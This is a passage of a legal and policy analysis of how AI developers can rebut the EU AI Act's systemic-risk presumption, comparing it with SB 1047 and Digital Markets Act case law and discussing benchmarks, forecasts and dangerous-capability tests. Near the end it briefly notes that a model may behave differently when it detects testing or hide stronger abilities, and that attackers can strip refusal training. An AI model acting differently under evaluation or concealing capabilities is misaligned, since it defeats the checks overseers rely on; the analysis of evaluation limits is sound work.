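| Who produces evidence | The provider | The developer, then both sides in any lawsuit |
| Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | The provider | The developer when it decides whether to claim; unclear in a lawsuit |
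| Standard | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risks | The developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| Whether duties apply meanwhile | Yes, until the Commission accepts the arguments | Yes, until the developer claims the exemption |
| Consequence of a mistaken exemption | The Commission can withdraw it, and the duties return | An unreasonable claim gives no protection, but the law forgives an honest error made before training if the developer reports it in time and stops running the model |

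In the EU, a provider whose test results are inconclusive keeps its duties. In California, a developer with the same results could not honestly have claimed the exemption, because it could not have ruled out danger. The drafts did not specify who would have had to persuade the court if the developer had claimed the exemption anyway and the attorney general had sued. The side that sues normally has to prove its case, which would have favoured the developer. But courts often require a party that relies on an exemption to prove that it qualifies, which would have favoured the state.

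### Demonstrating and calling into question

Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, a provider must "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risks. In its guidelines, the European Commission instead assesses whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. In ordinary English, demonstrating is the harder test, because a provider can give plain and serious reasons to doubt a presumption without establishing that it is false.

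Suppose the telecoms company forecasts its planned model's scores on five leading benchmarks. It expects the model to fall far behind the best models on three of them, and the forecast is too uncertain to tell on the other two. This evidence clearly casts doubt on the presumption, so the company might succeed under the guidelines. But it does not establish that the finished model will be weak, so the company would probably fail under a strict reading of the Act.

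The Commission applies its own phrase only to the capability argument. The guidelines contain no separate test for a provider that admits its model is among the most advanced but argues that it poses no systemic risk. That provider can rely only on the wording of the Act, and must demonstrate its claim.

Article 52(3), in the text published by the European Commission, does not settle what happens when a provider has solid evidence that falls just short of demonstrating the absence of systemic risk. The Commission must reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider was unable to demonstrate that absence. Only the second condition applies to this provider, so it could argue that the Commission is free to accept its arguments. The more natural reading is that the arguments fail, because Article 51 already classifies the model as one with systemic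 risk and only a successful demonstration can change that.

The guidelines are also ambiguous about the burden of proof. The European Commission writes that the provider bears "the burden of adducing evidence" that the presumption should not apply. Taken alone, this sounds like a burden of production, which John met in the Italian tax example by producing Mary's cheque. If so, a provider with decent evidence could shift the burden back to the Commission. But the Commission took the sentence almost word for word from recital 23 of the Digital Markets Act, another EU law, and the courts have already ruled on how the burden works under that law.

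### The same words in the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. A gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched position. The law presumes that a company meets these criteria if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. To be presumed entrenched, the company must have met the user figures in each of the last three years.

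Article 3(5) lets a company contest the presumption. Its first paragraph, which is very close to Article 52(2) of the AI Act, allows the company to present, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," it is not a gatekeeper. Under the next two paragraphs, the Commission may reject the arguments at once if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If they do, it may open a market investigation, a longer inquiry into whether the company is a gatekeeper.

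In the platform law, "manifestly call into question" is the test for whether an argument deserves an investigation. The AI Act has no equivalent screening stage. Its lawmakers adopted something very like the first paragraph of the platform law's Article 3(5) but left out the other two. The Commission later reintroduced the phrase in its guidelines as the test for the final decision.

This could help providers or hurt them. A platform that meets the test gets an inquiry, which may still go against it, while an AI provider that meets the same test seems to get its model out of the systemic-risk category outright. But officials who know they won't examine the case again may accept only arguments that are close to conclusive. The AI Office could avoid both problems by asking for access to the model before it decides, which would serve much of the purpose of an investigation. The provider would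 still be worse off than a platform in one respect, because the systemic-risk duties apply while it waits for a decision, whereas a platform has no gatekeeper duties until the Commission designates it.

### How platforms have fared

Several companies have successfully contested the presumption. In 2023 the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser without opening an investigation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a commentary on the ByteDance litigation. The Commission did open market investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services, and in 2024 it decided not to designate any of the four.

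Wolters Kluwer found that every company that reached a market investigation avoided designation. In practice, the decision to investigate has determined the outcome, so it may matter less than it seems that the AI Act has no such stage. But few companies have been investigated, and the Commission may have investigated only the cases it already found convincing.

A platform can also argue, under recital 23, that its service is small compared with others of the same kind. Bing, for example, could argue this because it has far fewer users than Google's search engine. The argument closely resembles an AI provider's claim that its model is well behind the leaders, so the acceptances are somewhat encouraging for providers of mid-ranking models.

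ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, almost three times the user threshold. ByteDance argued that its EU turnover was low and that its market value came mainly from its business in China. It also argued that TikTok's users had accounts on rival platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission rejected these arguments in September 2023 without opening an investigation.

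The General Court (2024), the EU court that first hears such challenges, upheld the decision in *ByteDance v Commission*. It held that the company bears the burden of proof and that its arguments must undermine the presumptions "with a high degree of plausibility". It rejected ByteDance's proposal that mere doubts or prima facie evidence (evidence that suffices unless someone rebuts it) should be enough to trigger an investigation. But it added that a company does not have to disprove the presumption "once and for all".

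The General Court was more generous about the kind of evidence a company may use. Evidence need not be in figures, as long as it relates directly to a presumption. The Commission and ByteDance agreed that the list of evidence in recital 23 was only illustrative, and the court confirmed this. For the presumption of an entrenched position, the list included only the number of years a company had been above the thresholds, which is what triggers the presumption. If companies could use nothing else, they could never rebut it, even though Article 3(5) makes it rebuttable. A court that reasons this way should be reluctant to read the AI Act so that the no-risk argument can never succeed.

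### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, where 15 judges heard the case in May 2026. According to *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026), ByteDance's lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also used other platforms, and a Commission lawyer answered that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok.

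The dispute about the legal test matters more for the AI Act. ByteDance argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, a demanding one for avoiding designation outright and an easier one for obtaining an investigation. It reasoned that a company that has to file everything at once cannot know how much evidence the Commission will want. The company should therefore only have to cast doubt on the presumption at first, and could argue about its actual status during the investigation. The Commission replied that there is one test, and that the burden stays on the company even during an investigation. Wolters Kluwer finds ByteDance's reasoning sensible but doubts that it would lower the standard much, because "manifestly" already requires unmistakably clear evidence.

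If ByteDance is right, the Commission's AI guidelines apply the platform law's easier test in a procedure for which lawmakers wrote only the harder one. Providers would welcome the easier test, but a court could hold that the guidelines are too lenient. If the Commission is right, the two phrases set the same standard, so it matters little which one an official quotes in a decision on an AI model.

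On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi recommended that the Court of Justice dismiss the appeal, but the judges are free to disagree. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and explained that arguments must be "genuinely compelling", with no easily identifiable weaknesses. He also concluded that the Commission has to open an investigation when a company meets the standard, even though Article 3(5) provides only that it "may". The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

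It is unclear how Biondi's view of the word "may" would apply to the AI Act, under which the Commission has no investigation to open. A court that followed his reasoning might decide that the Commission must accept compelling arguments about a model, or at least that it must examine the model further before rejecting them.

For now, AI providers most likely face the standard from the ByteDance judgment, because the Commission has adopted the platform law's wording and defends a single test in court. Nobody can say exactly how much evidence that standard requires. Schrepel searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment.

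### Should developers carry the burden?

The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the evidence. A developer knows what is in its training data, has scores from every stage of training and can run more tests. The Commission starts with only a compute figure and whatever the developer files. Putting the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to test, because missing tests count against it. If the Commission had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could improve its position by testing as little as possible.

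Opponents can reply that the Commission has the power to demand documents and evaluate models, so it does not depend on the company's cooperation. This is a good answer for a single model but less convincing for dozens, because the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. If the Commission bears the burden of proof without enough staff to meet it, it will lose cases it should have won.

It also seems fair that the developer should pay to find out whether a very large model is dangerous. The developer chose to train it and will earn the revenue from it, while most of the people who might suffer from its misuse have no say.

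This assumes that large training runs usually produce dangerous models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, doubt that compute is a good enough sign of risk. They argue that the EU threshold could misclassify models that took a lot of compute but play little part in society, and miss smaller systems built into critical infrastructure. They also ask why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as a systemic risk only when it comes from the most advanced models. If most models above 10^25 FLOP are harmless, the law makes many companies prove that their models are harmless when it should have presumed so.

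This is mainly an objection to the threshold. Lawmakers could answer it by presuming danger only where danger is likely, for instance by raising the compute threshold, while keeping the burden of proof on developers of the models still covered.

The most common complaint is that developers would have to prove a negative, since a poor score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the ability. The seriousness of this problem depends on what developers have to prove. It was serious under SB 1047, whose exemption required developers to rule out an ability altogether, even if other people modified the model. The EU's capability argument requires only a comparison with other models, and ordinary test results can support a claim that one model is well behind another if testers made a similar effort with both.

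Moving the burden to the regulator would not remove the difficulty either. Officials, who would know the model less well than its developer, would have to find a dangerous ability that the developer's own staff might have missed. If they found nothing, the model would be exempt, even though failing to find a danger is equally weak evidence of safety whoever does the searching.

Cost is a better objection. The platform law applies its high standard to companies with billions of euros in turnover or market value, which can afford economists and lawyers. A provider can cross the AI Act's threshold with a training run that costs about $7 million at 2024 prices. Suppose a well-supported rebuttal costs $500,000 in outside testing, staff time and legal fees. That is about 7% of the cost of a $7 million run but 0.1% of a $500 million run. A small provider might accept unnecessary duties because contesting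 them is expensive, or keep its next model below the threshold to avoid that choice.

Defenders of the burden can point out that the $7 million excludes staff and experiments, so a company that trains at this scale is seldom very small. This argument will weaken as computing becomes cheaper.

The provider and the Commission could share the burden of proof. A provider would have produced enough evidence if its model scored below a published cutoff, and the Commission could then reject its arguments only for a specific reason, such as the model's unusual skill in one dangerous area or signs of careless testing. The provider would still supply the evidence it is best placed to produce, and even a small company would know the cost in advance. The Commission could probably do much of this by explaining in its guidelines what counts as sufficiently substantiated. But a provider that must file before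 training would not yet have test results.

### The cost of each mistake

How strong the evidence should be depends on what happens when the decision is wrong. If a regulator exempts a dangerous model, society suffers harm that the duties would have prevented. If it refuses to exempt a harmless one, the provider spends money for nothing. A simple rule weighs the two. The regulator should exempt a model when

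p × H < C

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, given the evidence, H is the harm the duties would avert if it is dangerous, and C is the cost of the duties. Equivalently, the regulator should exempt the model when p is below the break-even probability, C/H.

H is smaller than the total damage a dangerous model might do, because most models that are dangerous will never cause a disaster and the duties will not prevent every disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with the duties costs the telecoms company €5 million and that, given the evidence, its model has a 1% probability of being dangerous. A dangerous model might enable a cyberattack that does €10 billion of damage, and the duties would halve the chance of such an attack. The regulator is unsure how likely the attack would be without the duties, so it tries three estimates.

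| Chance that a dangerous model leads to the attack | Harm the duties avert (H) | Break-even probability (C/H) | Expected harm averted (p × H) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €50 million | 10% | €0.5 million | Exempt |
| 5% | €250 million | 2% | €2.5 million | Exempt |
| 20% | €1 billion | 0.5% | €10 million | Keep the duties |

The model and the test results are the same in each row. The decision changes because of an estimate that has little to do with the model. Experts could easily disagree about that estimate by a factor of 20, so two officials could agree on everything the provider's tests showed and still reach opposite decisions.

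By the same rule, "more likely than not" would be a poor standard for an exemption. The regulator would exempt a model with a 49% chance of being dangerous, which makes sense only if the duties cost about half as much as the harm they avert. With the middle estimate, the regulator should be at least 98% sure that the model is harmless. The search company that was 97% confident about its model would narrowly fail, but it would pass easily with the lowest estimate. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, H would be much larger and the required confidence higher still, so a strict standard like SB 1047's "reasonably exclude the possibility" suits harms of that kind.

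The answer also depends on when the Commission decides. If the telecoms company has already spent €3 million of the €5 million, an exemption saves only €2 million. With the middle estimate, the break-even probability then falls from 2% to 0.8%, so a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous no longer qualifies. Refusal has become the better decision because the Commission delayed, and the company could fairly resent that.

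Lighter duties lead to a similar result. If they cost €200,000 and still averted €250 million of harm, the break-even probability would be 0.08%, and few tests could show that the probability is lower than that. This supports a transparency law that gives developers no way to win an exemption, such as SB 53, unless lighter duties prevent much less harm, which they probably do.

The rule leaves out the cost of contesting and reviewing a classification, and an exemption should save more than that. It also leaves out the fact that the provider pays C while strangers suffer most of H. Someone who thinks endangering other people is worse than burdening a company might reasonably give H extra weight.

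EU law does not require officials to make this calculation, because the capability argument depends on how a model ranks against others, not on p. The Commission could consider the costs only indirectly, when deciding how close to the frontier a model must be to count as having high-impact capabilities.

### How closely EU courts review the decision

A provider that loses can challenge the decision in the General Court, but the judges will not test the model themselves. In complex technical and economic matters, EU courts generally leave the Commission some room for judgement. They check that its facts are accurate, that its evidence is reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion, and that it followed the procedure and gave reasons. The Court of Justice described this approach in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case. The courts decide questions of law themselves. They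 would probably defer to the Commission on which benchmarks best measure capability, but not on whether it may apply the "manifestly" test or refuse to consider safeguards.

In the ByteDance case, the General Court reviewed the Commission's decision closely enough to find two mistakes. The Commission had treated ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, but the court held that a company could use low turnover, along with other facts, to show that its presence in the EU was limited. The Commission had also failed to tell ByteDance that it thought the company had an ecosystem (a set of connected services). According to Wolters Kluwer, neither mistake changed the outcome. The court found that ByteDance had not proved that obstacles in Europe kept it from using its global wealth there, and that the Commission's other reasons about the ecosystem were sufficient.

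An AI provider should expect the same treatment. If the Commission rejects the telecoms company's arguments for three independent reasons and misreads a benchmark in one of them, the company will probably still lose, because it has to show an error that could have changed the result.

The rules on evidence may be a bigger obstacle. ByteDance could not give the General Court rebuttal evidence that it had not first given the Commission. According to Schrepel, Biondi went further and concluded that a platform must file all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. Schrepel contrasts this with ordinary competition law, under which a company may present new evidence to the General Court.

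Article 52(2) of the AI Act also contains the words "with its notification". If the courts read them just as strictly, the telecoms company's poor test results would arrive too late to count. But a court would have good reason to be more flexible with AI models, because a platform already has users and revenue when it notifies and can collect its evidence in time, whereas an AI provider may not yet have a model.

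Competitors may also be able to sue. Wolters Kluwer reports that Opera, which makes a rival browser, has prompted a General Court case over the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft's services. A competitor of an exempt AI provider might try the same. It would first have to find out about the exemption, which the Commission might not announce, and then show that the decision affected it closely enough to give it the right to sue.

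The Commission has had mixed results in court under the Digital Markets Act. In June 2026 an EU court partly sided with Meta (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026). In July the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Apple had disputed that the App Store's versions for different devices were one service, but the court held that they were because they all connect app developers with users. The Commission might use similar reasoning to defend its practice of treating every update of an AI model as the same model.

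Both Apple and ByteDance had been waiting since September 2023. The General Court fast-tracked ByteDance's case but still took eight months after the company sued, and it refused to suspend the designation in the meantime. Apple waited almost three years for its first judgment. If an AI provider's challenge to a rejection took that long, the provider would probably have replaced the model before the court ruled, after carrying the systemic-risk duties for most of the model's commercial life.

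## What evidence could show that a model above the threshold is not dangerous?

Most of the evidence a provider can gather is about how capable its model is rather than how dangerous it is. That evidence suits the EU's capability argument, which only requires the model to be less capable than the most advanced ones. It is less useful for the no-risk argument or an exemption like SB 1047's, which both require showing that the model could not do serious harm.

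The European Commission asks a provider for achieved or forecast benchmark results, along with details of the model's design, training, inputs and outputs, and tools. These details mainly help to explain test results. For instance, the telecoms company's model was weak despite the compute used to train it because its training data contained duplicated web pages. Training on the same page ten times takes ten times the compute but teaches the model little more. Without test results, an official could only guess how weak the model was. Some details can also change after the decision, since a provider can give a finished model new tools without retraining it.

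### Forecasts made before training

A provider that notifies the Commission before training has no test results, so it has to forecast them. It can train a series of small models using the planned method, each with more compute than the last, and measure how performance improves. It then extends the trend to the full-sized model.

Suppose the telecoms company rates its trial models on a scale of general capability. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores −2.0 and one trained with 10^24 FLOP scores −1.0, so a tenfold increase in compute adds one point. The planned model will use 12 times as much compute as the larger trial model, which equals 1.08 tenfold increases (the base-10 logarithm of 12). Its forecast score is therefore −1.0 + 1.08, or about 0.08.

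Extrapolating from smaller trial models works well for predicting a model's error in guessing the next token, which falls smoothly as compute grows, but benchmark scores are harder to forecast. On a difficult multiple-choice test, every trial model may do no better than chance, so the company has no trend to extend, and the full-sized model may then do much better. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) call predicting capability this way "still elusive" in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They are more optimistic about predicting general capability, citing a 2024 comparison of many existing models in which three underlying measures explained 97% of the variation in benchmark results and rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

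A trend can also break, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of its own models, lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was roughly on trend. This mildly supports forecasting, but METR assessed the model after it was finished.

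A forecast based on pre-training also leaves out whatever the provider does to the model afterwards. The mathematics experiments cited by Erben and colleagues showed that a little extra training can raise scores a lot. A provider should therefore put its trial models through the later training as well, and forecast a range instead of a single figure.

Forecasts are accurate enough to show that a planned model will be far behind the leading models, but not that it will be just behind them. The Commission could reduce the risk of accepting a forecast by requiring the provider to submit the model's actual scores when training ends. In its acceptance decisions, the Commission already requires providers to notify it again if the facts change substantially, and a model that scores clearly above its forecast should count as such a change.

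### Combining benchmarks into one score

A model may score close to the leading models in mathematics but far below them in programming, so someone must decide how to judge its overall capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed a way to combine several benchmarks into one score and compare it with a reference model's score. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

The method starts with a table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single number can capture much of the difference between them. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique, finds that number. It first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the average result on each and dividing by how widely the results vary. It then finds the weighted sum of the results that spreads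 the models out the most. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat this sum as a measure of general capability.

They tested the idea on 33 models and four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, which has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, which has short programming exercises.

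Let M, G, L and H be a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions, so that 70% is 0.70. The formula is:

Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the table a score of about zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because its results varied least, so a gain of one percentage point on it is more unusual. On the common scale, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights of 23% to 26%. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore also offer a simpler version that is close to a plain average.

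The cut-off is the score of a model that the regulator considers borderline. For example, if that model were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, any model scoring 0.99 or higher would count as having high-impact capabilities.

To save money, a provider would run the tests in stages. If its model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, testing would end and the model would not count as having high-impact capabilities. Otherwise the provider would run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only a model that passed this stage would need the remaining benchmarks and the combined score. The full proposal would add two final tests of independent work, one on fixing real software and one on machine-learning engineering, but the formula does not include them. All the percentages are illustrative.

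Suppose a publisher and a bank have each trained a model above the EU threshold. The publisher's model passes the first stage with 70% on MMLU-Pro, and the second with 45% on GPQA-diamond and 60% on MATH-level-5. It then scores 85% on HumanEval. Its combined score is 1.82 + 1.47 + 1.38 + 1.68 − 5.25, or about 1.10, which is above GPT-4o's. The bank's model also passes both stages, with 66% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA-diamond and 50% on MATH-level-5, and scores the same 85% on HumanEval. Its combined score is 1.72 + 1.37 + 1.15 + 1.68 − 5.25, or about 0.67. Only the bank could use its score as evidence that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

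| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's model (invented) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Bank's model (invented) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |

The method could matter for real models such as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained Llama with about four times the EU's threshold compute, yet it scores well below GPT-4o. It misses the cut-off on GPQA-diamond and barely passes on MATH-level-5. The proposal is unclear on whether missing one of the two is enough to end the testing, but Llama would fall below the line either way.

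### How far to trust the score

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small errors would change the ranking. When they added random noise, typically about 5 percentage points, to every result, roughly 4% of model pairs swapped places. Removing any one benchmark had a similar effect. They describe the checks as preliminary, but the overall order seems fairly stable.

A provider cares more about which side of the line its model is on than about how the models rank overall. If each of the four results has an independent random error of about 2.5 points, the combined score has an error of about 0.13. The publisher's model is 0.11 above the line, so repeating the tests would put it below the line about one time in five. The bank's model is 0.32 below the line and would rarely cross it. A regulator could treat scores within about 0.25 of the line as inconclusive, in which case a provider in the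 EU would probably keep its duties.

Forecasts make this worse, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose the bank had forecast its results before training and the finished model did 5 points better on every benchmark. The model's score would be 1.18 instead of 0.67, and the Commission would have exempted a model that was above the line.

The choice of reference model has a greater effect than any of these errors. Hobbhahn and colleagues called GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Their table includes o1-preview, an early version of o1, with a score of 2.79. If that score were the cutoff, only two of the 33 models would reach it, and the publisher's model would be far below. PCA can rank models, but the Commission must still decide how close to the best a model must be to count as one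 of the most advanced. Publishing a reference model would at least let providers know what the Commission had decided.

### Benchmarks that have aged

The four benchmarks can no longer distinguish the leading models from those somewhat behind them. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought that HumanEval might have reached this point and that MMLU-Pro was close to it. In their tests, OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. GPQA-diamond had the most room for higher scores, with a best result of 72% in their table, but Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

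Suppose a leading model in 2026 scores 90%, 93%, 99% and 98% on the four benchmarks, and a mid-ranking one scores 88%, 88%, 97% and 97%. Their combined scores are 4.35 and 4.07, a smaller gap than the one between the publisher's and the bank's models. Yet the leading model might be able to finish a week-long software project that the other could not. A provider relying on these benchmarks would have trouble showing that its model was well behind the leading one, even if it was.

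The proposal's rule for dropping saturated benchmarks is too strict. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. Some benchmarks have wrong answers marked as right, so even an excellent model may never get that close. The regulator could lower the maximum score it assumes to allow for these errors. A better rule would drop a benchmark from the final comparison once the gap between leading and mid-ranking models was no larger than the normal variation between runs.

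Old benchmarks can still identify very weak models. If the telecoms company's model scores 55% on MMLU-Pro in a properly run test, it is not among the most advanced models of 2026. These benchmarks could therefore stay as a first stage, with higher cut-offs, and harder tests could replace them in the final comparison.

The replacements should be long tasks that leading models still sometimes fail. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it used an open-ended research task that ends in a written report, and a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It also had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. A regulator could combine similar evidence using the same statistical method, as long as it also ran the new tests on some older models for comparison.

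Such tests fit badly with the rest of the proposal. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted public benchmarks that one person could run in at most three days for no more than about $1,000. Long tasks are likely to cost more, and developers can train on public tests. A regulator could keep the tasks secret and run them itself, but only for models that passed the cheap stage. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, cut-offs and reference models every six months, which now looks like a minimum. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that capabilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

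### Relative capability and danger

Even a perfect ranking would not show that a weaker model was harmless. The bank's model could have an ordinary overall score and still be unusually good at finding security holes, a skill that none of the four benchmarks tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

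Specialised models show the problem most clearly. The developer of ESM3, a protein-design model, trained it on biological data with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. ESM3 does not process human language, so it cannot be tested on MMLU-Pro. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared its abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from intention to release, and judged that it could plausibly make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation.

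They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. But the case is enough to show that a narrow range of inputs and outputs alone is poor evidence of safety. The risk depends on the kind of data the model handles. A model limited to proteins might be able to cause serious harm, but there is no obvious way for one limited to weather data to do so.

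Tests of dangerous capabilities provide direct evidence. Testers give the model tasks that an attacker would need to complete, such as breaking into a practice network or solving problems in growing a virus, and compare its results with what people can do without it. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the JRC, Vanschoren (2025) argues for using targeted tests alongside measures of general capability. He writes that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier may still be dangerous.

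Tests do not cover every risk equally well, however. The EU's Code of Practice singles out four types of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Vanschoren considers tests for cyberattacks quite mature but those for manipulation at an early stage. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A provider that concedes its model is among the most advanced has to address every type of risk, so it cannot yet make a complete case from tests alone.

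Many "safety benchmarks" measure how a model responds when someone asks it for help with something harmful. A model may do well because it knows nothing useful or because its developer trained it to refuse. Refusal training is a safeguard, so it does not count toward an exemption in the EU, and an attacker may be able to remove it. A good result is therefore weak grounds for an exemption unless testers first remove the refusals. A bad result is more informative because it shows that the model will produce harmful material without any modification.

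Vanschoren proposes using safety tests as a second trigger for classification, alongside capability. To limit the cost, he would require expensive tests only for models that are above a capability cut-off or intended for high-risk uses. The second trigger would help regulators find dangerous models that rank low on general benchmarks. For a provider seeking an exemption, a clean result would only remove one reason to refuse it.

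### Why a failed task proves little

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, given the model too little time or left out a tool it needed. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation can make a capable model seem incapable.

In the JRC study, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom of 33 models, with a score of −2.66. It kept running out of its allotted text before giving an answer. It got 7% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues warned readers about the error. But R1 scored only 50% on MMLU-Pro, so under the staged procedure, testing would have stopped after that one benchmark and R1 would have been judged to lack high-impact capabilities. A regulator should ask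 for samples of a model's answers as well as its scores, because the samples would have shown this problem at once.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model completes an attack once in every 20 tries, on average. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who can make 50 attempts and tell when one has worked will succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). Even after 20 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate an attacker with 20 tries would almost certainly succeed. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate was below 1%, and the result would apply only to the prompts and tools they used.

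A clean test result is stronger evidence of safety when the tests are less likely to miss a real danger. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the testers find nothing. If their tests would miss a dangerous ability 60% of the time, the chance of danger falls only to 13%. If they would miss it 5% of the time, the chance falls to about 1.2%. Under the middle estimate used earlier, the regulator should exempt the model only if the chance is below 2%, so only the tests with the 5% miss rate would justify an exemption.

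A model's failure at an easy task is better evidence that it is not dangerous than its failure at a hard one. A model that cannot fix a simple bug after many tries, with good tools, is unlikely to write a new attack on a power grid. The telecoms company could build a convincing case by showing that its model fails at the basic steps that every serious attack requires. A provider whose model completes most of the steps and fails only at the last one has a much weaker case, because a small improvement might let the model complete that step too.

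Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. METR gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could do. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

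How much elicitation is enough depends on the purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues want only to compare models, so they specify a standard prompt and simple tools and do not try to get the best possible performance. That is reasonable for a ranking if every model gets the same treatment, though R1 shows that this can still be unfair. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability requires more, because an attacker can use whatever works best. Testers should fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and let specialists work with it for weeks.

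Testers must also allow for methods that nobody has tried yet. In the power-grid example from SB 1047, the model completed 48 tasks, 12 short of the danger level. Testers can judge whether that margin is enough by looking at how much comparable models improved after release through better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If they typically gained 15 tasks within two years, a margin of 12 is too small. Older models are an imperfect guide to the effect of new methods, but using them is better than choosing a margin without evidence.

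A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report, along with the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A provider can therefore get a misleading result even when it isn't trying to make the model look weak.

### How many people use the model

A provider might argue that few people will use its model. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They are mainly concerned with biased or misleading answers, which do little harm in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. A model need not be highly capable to do this.

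Low reach is good evidence that a model will not cause harms that depend on wide use, but it does little to rule out the harms that most worry lawmakers, because one person with access could use the model to attack a hospital network or design a pathogen. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also covers significant impact through either reach or foreseeable harm, so a provider that rules out significant impact through reach must still address foreseeable harm. Röttger and colleagues think that wide reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, though they consider it almost certain that widely used models are already doing some harm.

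A provider can lose its exemption if its model later reaches many business users. When the Commission considers designating a model, Annex XIII requires it to presume a high impact on the market once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The bank's model might be weak enough to escape the 10^25 presumption and then reach that many business users a year later.

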